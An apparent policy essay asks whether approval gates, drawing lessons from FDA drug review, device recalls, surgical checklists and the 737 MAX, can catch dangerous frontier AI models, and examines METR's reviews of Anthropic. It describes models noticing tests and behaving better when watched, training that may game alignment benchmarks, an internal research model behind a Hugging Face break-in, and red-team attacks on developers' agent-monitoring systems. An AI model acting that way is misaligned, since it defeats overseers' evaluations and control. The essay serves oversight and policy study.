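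A model used internally may also have weaker safeguards. Companies often experiment with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones. They have less commercial reason to make a model reliable for their own staff than for customers, and may discover its faults only after something goes wrong. The model could also have much broader permissions than a public version, such as the ability to change the code that trains or monitors its successors.

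Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was speculative, because companies had published little about their internal practices. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided direct evidence. OpenAI describes it as the most severe activity of its kind by the company's models so far, and says it was driven mainly by a highly capable research model available only to OpenAI staff.

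The natural response is to move the checks earlier. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting access to people who need it and setting up a board to oversee these decisions. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for frontier training, but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

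Approval gates earlier in development bring back some of the problems of ordinary change approval, because developers train and test models constantly. No board could keep up if it had to approve each of the 141,000 hacking-test runs that Anthropic reviewed.

Reviewers could instead approve the conditions for a whole series of runs: what the model can reach, who watches it and who can stop it. Software would then enforce those conditions on every run. This would also make the review easier, because engineers can test directly whether a network restriction or a shutdown works, while nobody can yet confidently show that a highly capable model is safe.

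## Does approval before use prevent severe harm in medicine and aviation?

Drug regulators and aviation authorities approve products before use because a faulty one can kill. Their record is therefore a better test than software outages of whether approval prevents rare, severe harm, and it provides moderate evidence that it does. American reviewers have rejected drugs that appeared to kill more patients than existing treatments did, and nobody has shown that a change advisory board has done anything comparable. But regulators have also approved dangerous products, and researchers can rarely compare similar products with and without approval because the law usually requires it for all of them.

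### What drug reviewers stop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, based mainly on trials in patients. Its most famous success was keeping thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, off the US market. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data. While the application was pending, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States.

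Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, had not predicted that it would cause birth defects. Delaying approval helped because people in other countries were already taking the drug, so the birth defects were discovered while the FDA was still reviewing it. If a developer releases an AI model everywhere on the same day, no country can learn about its harms from earlier use elsewhere.

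*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) gives a more systematic account. It covers 302 applications for new active ingredients that companies submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and 73.5% in the end. In trials of 11 of the rejected drugs, patients given the new drug died at a higher rate than patients given the comparison treatment. The FDA did not later approve any of the 11.

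Some of those differences in death rates may have been due to chance, and nobody can count the lives saved because the drugs never went on sale. But reviewers were acting on deaths in a trial, which is much firmer evidence than a board gets from an engineer's description of a database upgrade.

The reviews also delayed useful drugs. Of the 151 applications that failed at first, 71 later succeeded, after a median delay of 435 days during which patients went without the drug. In 24 of the 151, though, the reviewers were unsure that the company had chosen the right dose, and settling that question can make a drug safer.

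Much of the screening happens before a company applies to the FDA. Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that one in six drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. Companies would abandon many of the others even without review, since a drug that doesn't work is hard to sell, but the prospect of review forces them to run trials good enough to show whether a drug works. An approval step that demands strong evidence can therefore prevent harm even if the regulator approves nearly every application.

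### What gets through

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety announcements. At least one of these events affected 71 drugs (32%), and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

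The FDA rarely approved a drug that it later had to remove, but it often learned of serious risks only after years of use, partly because the trials before approval were small. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, for drugs against serious diseases. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) found that the main trials behind these approvals had a median of 164 patients and lasted a median of 10 months. By the 3/n rule, a side effect that none of 164 patients suffered could still affect up to 1.8% of users. The later confirmatory trials, with a median of 520 patients, would lower that limit to about 0.6%.

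Downing and colleagues found that later safety events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for other drugs, after adjusting for other characteristics. Thinner evidence at approval is a plausible cause, but these drugs also tend to treat more serious illnesses, and the study could not fully separate the two effects.

In a newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) report that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action after accelerated approval. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Under their stricter definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify. The study also had no comparison group of cancer drugs given standard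 approval.

It also reports that when the FDA had told companies to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 other drugs. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it already suspected those drugs. But closer study also reveals more harm, so a drug with many warnings may be one that people have examined well. Incident counts for AI developers have the same problem, since the company that discloses the most can look the most dangerous.

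In 2007, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over approved drugs, allowing it to require new studies and label changes. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 164 drugs approved before the law took effect with 396 approved afterwards in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken safety action on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that chance could explain. Among drugs that faced action within five years, the median time to action was 3.1 years for the earlier drugs and 1.8 years for the later ones. The researchers cautioned that the study was not designed to establish cause, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. If the law did lead to faster action, it spared patients more than a year of exposure to risks that the original review had missed.

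### Decisions made just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA. In return, the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline, usually ten months for a standard drug and six for an urgent one. It can lose money if it misses too many deadlines. These deadlines gave researchers a way to study what happens when reviewers run out of time.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, the figures were corrected to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own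 records were missing some too.

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Moving four of those 13 to the second group would narrow the gap to about 11% versus 7%. With so few cases, a dispute over how to classify a handful of drugs can change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up study of 337 drugs, found that approvals did cluster before deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the second figure must be based on very few drugs. The researchers suspect that reviewers under pressure spend too little time on the final stages, when they settle the label warnings and the risk-management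 plan.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this dataset also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected it, the link with deadlines was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

Downing's team then found that drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. This is useful support from a different group of researchers, but many of the drugs were the same.

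*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) compares drugs by month of approval instead of by formal deadline. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. In the US and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, although the US estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Companies did not appear to time risky applications for December, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for this in the US data did not remove the effect.

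Together, the studies make it likely that hurried approvals let more risks through, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An AI developer that announces a launch date before its safety review ends may put its reviewers under similar time pressure.

A longer review doesn't necessarily mean a safer drug. Downing and colleagues found less than half the usual rate of safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with reviews of more than 400 days had safety problems sooner. This is probably because reviewers finish quickly when a drug is plainly safe and take longer when it worries them. For the same reason, a survey comparing slow and fast reviews of AI models could make careful review look harmful.

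Disagreement among FDA reviewers may lead to earlier warnings about a drug's risks. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. At least one reviewer had disagreed with colleagues about 42 of them. Of those 42, 38% had a later safety action, compared with 62% of the rest. The disputed drugs also more often carried a boxed warning from the start, perhaps because of the disagreement. But a drug that already has the FDA's strongest warning has less need of a new one, so the disputed drugs could have had fewer later safety actions even if the disagreement prevented no harm.

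### Medical devices and the missing denominator

Drugs all go through broadly the same approval process, but medical devices reach the American market by two main routes. The stricter one, premarket approval, requires clinical testing and inspections and is meant for the riskiest devices. The lighter one, 510(k), requires the maker to show that a device is similar to one already on sale, generally without a clinical trial. These two routes seem to allow a direct comparison of heavy and light approval.

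*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices reviewed through the lighter route. That percentage alone is almost no evidence of which route is safer. In Claims Journal (2011), an FDA spokeswoman called the result "not surprising" because most devices take the lighter route.

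*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on device regulation, reports that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared roughly 12,100 devices by the lighter route and granted about 835 approvals by the stricter one, most of them for changes to devices it had already approved. These totals allow only a rough comparison of recall rates, because they cover different years from the recalls. The 80 recalls would be about 0.7% of the lighter-route total. If just half of the other 33 recalls involved devices from the stricter route, they would be about 2% of its total, roughly three times the lighter route's rate.

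A larger study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), found a similar pattern. It followed 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Of the recalled devices, 97% had come through the lighter route, but at any given time a device from the stricter route was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

Neither half of that result shows the effect of approval, though the two could be quoted to support opposite policies. The FDA puts its most dangerous devices through the stricter route, so the comparison also reflects how dangerous the devices are. A faulty heart valve, for example, is much more likely to kill someone than a faulty bandage. The FCA's figures for banks had the same flaw, since boards there reviewed the riskiest changes.

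Recall rates vary by type of device even when the route is the same. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that, among devices cleared by the lighter route from 2008 to 2023, companies recalled 6.2% of those used in plastic surgery and 11.4% of the rest. A fair test of the two routes would have to compare very similar devices that went through different routes.

Zuckerman's reply to the FDA does not depend on the total number of devices cleared. She argued that none of the devices cleared through the lighter route should ever need a high-risk recall, because that route is meant for devices of low or moderate risk. Of the 80 recalled devices, 13 belonged to the FDA's own highest risk class. Those cases show that the FDA was sending some devices through the wrong route, which is a problem for any system that reserves close scrutiny for high-risk products.

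Close scrutiny before approval may not identify the devices that will fail. Yale researchers examined 193 high-risk devices that had passed the stricter approval route and found that most of what was known about them beforehand did not predict a recall, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. A sample that small could easily have missed modest associations. The researchers concluded that regulators need strong monitoring after approval.

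### A checklist before the first cut

Surgical checklists are a lighter kind of gate. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Nobody outside the team has to approve anything, so it resembles peer review more than an approval board. Researchers have measured its effect on deaths, both when hospitals adopted it for a study and when a health system required it.

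In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 operations before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements over the same period could account for some of the fall.

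Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

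The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Ontario estimate is consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it rules out a halving but not a modest benefit. Even a fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths among the roughly 106,000 later operations. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less to improve, although their mix of patients was different.

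The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and researchers who watched the results. Ontario's hospitals reported almost universal use, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon pausing to listen, and it is much easier to require a completed checklist than a real conversation. If that explains Ontario's results, regulators who require AI developers to hold a safety review should expect less benefit than the most committed developers get from holding one voluntarily.

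### How the 737 MAX passed

Commercial flying is extremely safe, and certification of new aircraft is one of several reasons, along with pilot training, maintenance and the investigation of every crash. But even a thorough and long-established certification process can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

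In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to work at lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as in the original design.

Some FAA officials who needed to know about that change did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it properly. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. As a result, the manuals that US airlines received did not explain MCAS.

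The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. This practice makes sense because the maker's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could not hire enough specialists to replace them. But those employees depend on the company for their careers. Ending delegation would not have been enough, because an FAA engineer working from an outdated description of MCAS could have approved it too. The reviewers needed independence and a way to learn how the software had changed.

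After the first crash, the FAA should have corrected what its review had missed. It calculated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened before the new software was ready, and the FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months.

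The FAA certified the MAX as a variation on a 1960s design, so it looked mainly at what was new. The lighter approval route for medical devices and OpenAI's practice of applying fewer requirements to models derived from one below its High threshold save effort in a similar way. All three assume that a small change to an accepted product changes the risk only slightly. That assumption was wrong for MCAS, which took up a few lines in a very long list of changes.

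### Why approval works better for a drug than for a model

The 11 drugs with higher death rates are the best evidence in these fields that approval stops severe harm. The reviewers succeeded because they could compare deaths among patients who took the drug and patients who did not. Nobody can run such a trial for the catastrophes that worry AI developers. Tests can show that a model can build a cyberattack, but estimating the expected number of deaths requires guessing who would use it and how well defenders would respond.

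A drug also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas an AI model may behave differently in testing than in deployment. Outputs from newer Claude models have more often included statements that the model was being tested. An AI product can also change after approval. A drug company cannot alter a formula overnight, but xAI changed Grok's behaviour with a few lines of instructions. Aircraft are somewhere in between in how easily they can be changed, and the FAA lost track of MCAS while Boeing was still revising it.

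Monitoring after approval takes time that AI developers rarely have. The first safety event for a new drug typically came about four years after approval. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. Most users would have moved to another model before researchers had gathered years of evidence on the first, and the old evidence might not apply to the new model. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, whereas regulators can withdraw a drug or ground a fleet.

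Even the best drug reviews are a limited guide to tail risk, because drugs usually harm patients one at a time and a regulator that misses a danger can act after the first hundred cases. A plane crash is closer to a catastrophe, but the FAA still had a chance to learn from the first one. Neither field has had to approve a product whose first serious failure might be too large to recover from. The tail-risk argument for requiring approval may still be right for such a product, but evidence from medicine and aviation is not enough to show that approval would work.

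The experience of medicine and aviation applies much more directly to AI systems with a narrow job than to general-purpose models. For the acne prescriptions in Utah, researchers could assign patients at random to the AI or to a doctor, count the side effects in each group and require a new review whenever the company changed the model. Outside testing of general-purpose models would supply some of the independent information that the FAA lacked, but testing what a model can do does not by itself measure the harm it causes.

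## Can reviewers recognise a dangerous model, and should they be outsiders?

A drug reviewer can count deaths in a trial, but a frontier model reviewer has to infer from tests what harm the model might do later. Current tests are good at showing that a model has a dangerous ability, but poor at showing that it lacks one or that it will behave well outside the test. In 2026, outside reviewers corrected some of developers' risk claims, most usefully when they could see internal data. No such correction is known to have stopped a release, so the case for letting outsiders approve or block releases still rests largely on argument.

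### From tests to a decision

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm, that safeguards stop people from using it for harm, or that it will not do harm of its own accord. Each claim needs a different kind of test.

Capability tests check what the model can do. Testers give it hard tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and try to draw out its best performance (elicitation). Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If a model completes a certain attack in 0.5% of attempts, testers who try ten times have about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times has about a 99% chance.

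These tests also stop being useful once models pass them easily, because they no longer show where a model's abilities end. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report of that month, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers are therefore losing the simplest safety argument, that a model can't do something, for the models that most need a safety argument.

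Safeguard tests check whether people can get past a model's refusals and filters. The results cover only the attacks that testers try, and only while the safeguards keep working. The same blogger reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which led it to revise its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. Either the tests missed the gap at release, or it opened later and only continued checking could have found it. Even a good test also goes out of date, because users give models tools and tasks that no tester thought of.

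An alignment assessment puts the model in situations where it could deceive someone or get around a restriction, and testers count how often it does. The count can mislead if the model notices the test and behaves better because of it. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be 0.3%. But if the model recognises a share *q* of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, the upper limit becomes

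3 / (n × (1 − q))

If *q* is 90%, only 100 of the 1,000 runs are informative, and the model could misbehave in 3% of ordinary uses. If *q* is 100%, no number of tests helps.

Nobody can measure *q* directly. Testers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may notice a test without writing that down. A rise in *q* can also look like progress. If it rose from 50% to 90%, testers would see misbehaviour fall by four-fifths even though the model behaved no better outside tests. This makes it hard to interpret the improvement in newer Claude models after the UK AI Security Institute's incident, because those models also mentioned tests more often.

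Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

A safety case combines the test results into one argument, which can be weak even if its conclusion is right. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

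METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The release decision may have been sound, but Anthropic had not shown that it was.

### Just under two

METR's next investigation at Anthropic had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and holding about 15 interviews.

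They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before safeguards and reviewers are ready. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets an early-warning threshold at twice the rate of progress the company made without AI's help.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

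METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

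In this case, the outsiders' independence was more useful than extra expertise, because Anthropic's staff already had the figures and had written down their doubts. The company left out those doubts when it stated that it was on the safer side of its own threshold, and the outsiders told the public about them.

But the outsiders also needed inside knowledge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published higher figures in its system cards, which describe new models and their tests. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and one for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Someone who looked only at released models could still have attributed the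 pattern to a single jump when Mythos appeared. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimate to about 1.9.

METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. That is quick for a study of this depth but far too slow for deployment approval, unless the developer waits for the result.

### What the redactions withhold

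Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe them in general terms. They included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

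The evidence that remains public supports a wide range of estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. In METR's main analysis, which uses a score combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

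A speed-up factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9 would mean that progress had nearly tripled in speed. Most of the METR team estimated about 2, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial and safety grounds. The safety argument has some force, since publishing methods for faster AI research could create the danger METR was studying. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic decides what to keep secret. A government agency could read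 the full evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena that evidence.

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could only report this. A drug company has a stronger reason to hand over its data, because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug if the data is missing.

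Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a developer could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. In her view, companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less time auditing those claims and more time producing new evidence. If she is right, a law that requires audits now could produce certificates backed by little evidence.

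### Independence and knowledge

DORA criticised change advisory boards because people far from a change may not understand it. Outside evaluators of AI models can have the same problem if the developer shows them too little.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before its release, relying mainly on information Anthropic supplied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. The table compares these two reviews with the acceleration study.

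| Review by METR | What the reviewers used | Time | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, before release | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, a few tests by METR | 10 working days of access to the model | Edit it, subject to METR's final approval |
| Misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Not published | Veto or redact it; it made no redactions |
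| Acceleration study | Extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

The reviewers with the most access published the conclusions that outsiders can check least. Three reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but giving reviewers more access probably conflicts somewhat with letting outsiders check their conclusions, because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. Even the acceleration study did not test the unreleased models, since METR neither asked for nor received access to them.

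The best evidence that outsiders find faults comes from attacks on monitoring systems. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee attacked parts of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the equivalent system at OpenAI. Both found vulnerabilities that were new to the developer. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

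These outside testers were specialists who worked inside the company and tried to break one system, whereas a review board reads descriptions of many changes. Neither exercise compared them with a fresh team of the company's own staff, who might have found the same weaknesses.

Close access can also weaken independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models for the work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Developers and evaluators both want to hire the few people who have the necessary skills.

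Outsiders who hold a developer's secrets are also a security risk. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key that worked only for public models, and they later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The trade-off is easier to see if we split the detection rate into three parts:

detection rate = chance of noticing the danger × chance of reporting it plainly × chance that the report changes the decision

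Suppose a company's own reviewers notice 60% of dangerous models, report half of what they notice, and change the decision half of the time. They would stop 15% of dangerous models. A distant auditor who notices only 20% but reports 90% of those would stop 9%, if managers change the decision just as often. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice 50% and report 80% of those, which would stop 20%. If a regulator had to act on 90% of the embedded evaluator's reports, the rate would rise to 36%. These invented numbers illustrate why access inside the company and the power to block a release are more effective together than separately.

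### Amodei's proposals and the leaked bill

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A waiting period would delay the use of much more capable models in AI research.

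The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. METR's acceleration study took 78 days, so a review of that depth would fit within 90 days but not 60. The 14 days that Anthropic is now trying are only long enough for something like the ten-day check of Mythos 5.1.

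Developers and the US government have tried parts of this programme on a small scale.

| Proposal | What anyone has tried by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers publish their own; METR found weaknesses in two of Anthropic's |
| Outside testing | Short tests before several releases, without licensed testers |
| Embedded evaluators | One 11-week study at Anthropic; OpenAI named its first assessors in November |
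| Power to block | The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June, without agreed criteria |
| Waiting period | Anthropic's 14-day experiment, with no results yet |

These trials show that companies can give outsiders access and that outsiders find mistakes. Nobody has tested whether the measures reduce incidents, or what would happen if an evaluator objected to a release that a company badly wanted.

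On 16 October, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

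The court test would have been hard to pass. METR found that the July models posed a low risk but had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. That might justify more safeguards, but it falls far short of proving that a catastrophe is imminent. If tests can rarely prove a model either safe or dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to provide the proof.

Amodei's November outline is stronger on each of these points. It includes licensed testers and would let the government block a model through a defined administrative process. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But an outline is easier to agree with than a bill, and the details of a bill could still weaken the proposal.

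Other developers have endorsed parts of the same approach. OpenAI's September proposal on safety documents for frontier training would also apply to every developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A shared requirement would reduce the advantage of skipping the checks, whereas a voluntary pledge does so only while everyone keeps it.

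### Too weak, too convenient or too slow

Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. He also expects that disputes over blocking decisions can't be avoided, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer. He estimates that even a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout.

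David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He had already argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) describes his suspicion that the alarm was a political tactic.

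Parts of the plan could favour large companies. Embedded evaluators and repeated risk assessments cost small and large developers about the same, so they would take a larger share of a small developer's budget. The waiting period is harder to see as favouring large companies, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, and the leading companies build most of those. Congress could address much of this concern by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

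Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic has done so. But a company cannot make its rivals slow down, which is the main reason for a law.

Critics of the industry share his distrust of its motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Whatever Amodei's motives, a company can still propose a good rule. The concern is more serious for details such as who licenses evaluators and who decides on redactions, where a small change in wording could let a company control its own reviewer.

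The worry about losing ground to China applies more to some of the five elements than to others. Evaluators can work alongside a company's staff without delaying anything, and a risk assessment need not cause delay if staff write it during training. But the waiting period and the power to block could shrink America's lead. Publishing more of the evidence could too, if Chinese developers used it to speed up their own research.

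### Closer reviewers, fixed criteria and risk tiers

Embedded evaluators address much of the complaint against distant boards. They can question the people who did the work, look at the data themselves, and start before a release is ready, so a review need not add weeks at the end. They could still become too close to the staff. Rotating them between companies might help, though they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. These claims are untested because none of the arrangements has lasted long enough.

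Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a launch is near. Anthropic's threshold gave METR something definite to check, but an exact threshold is of limited use when nobody can measure the acceleration precisely. Taken at face value, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means the true acceleration was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Whether a model counts as over the threshold then depends on how the company handles that uncertainty.

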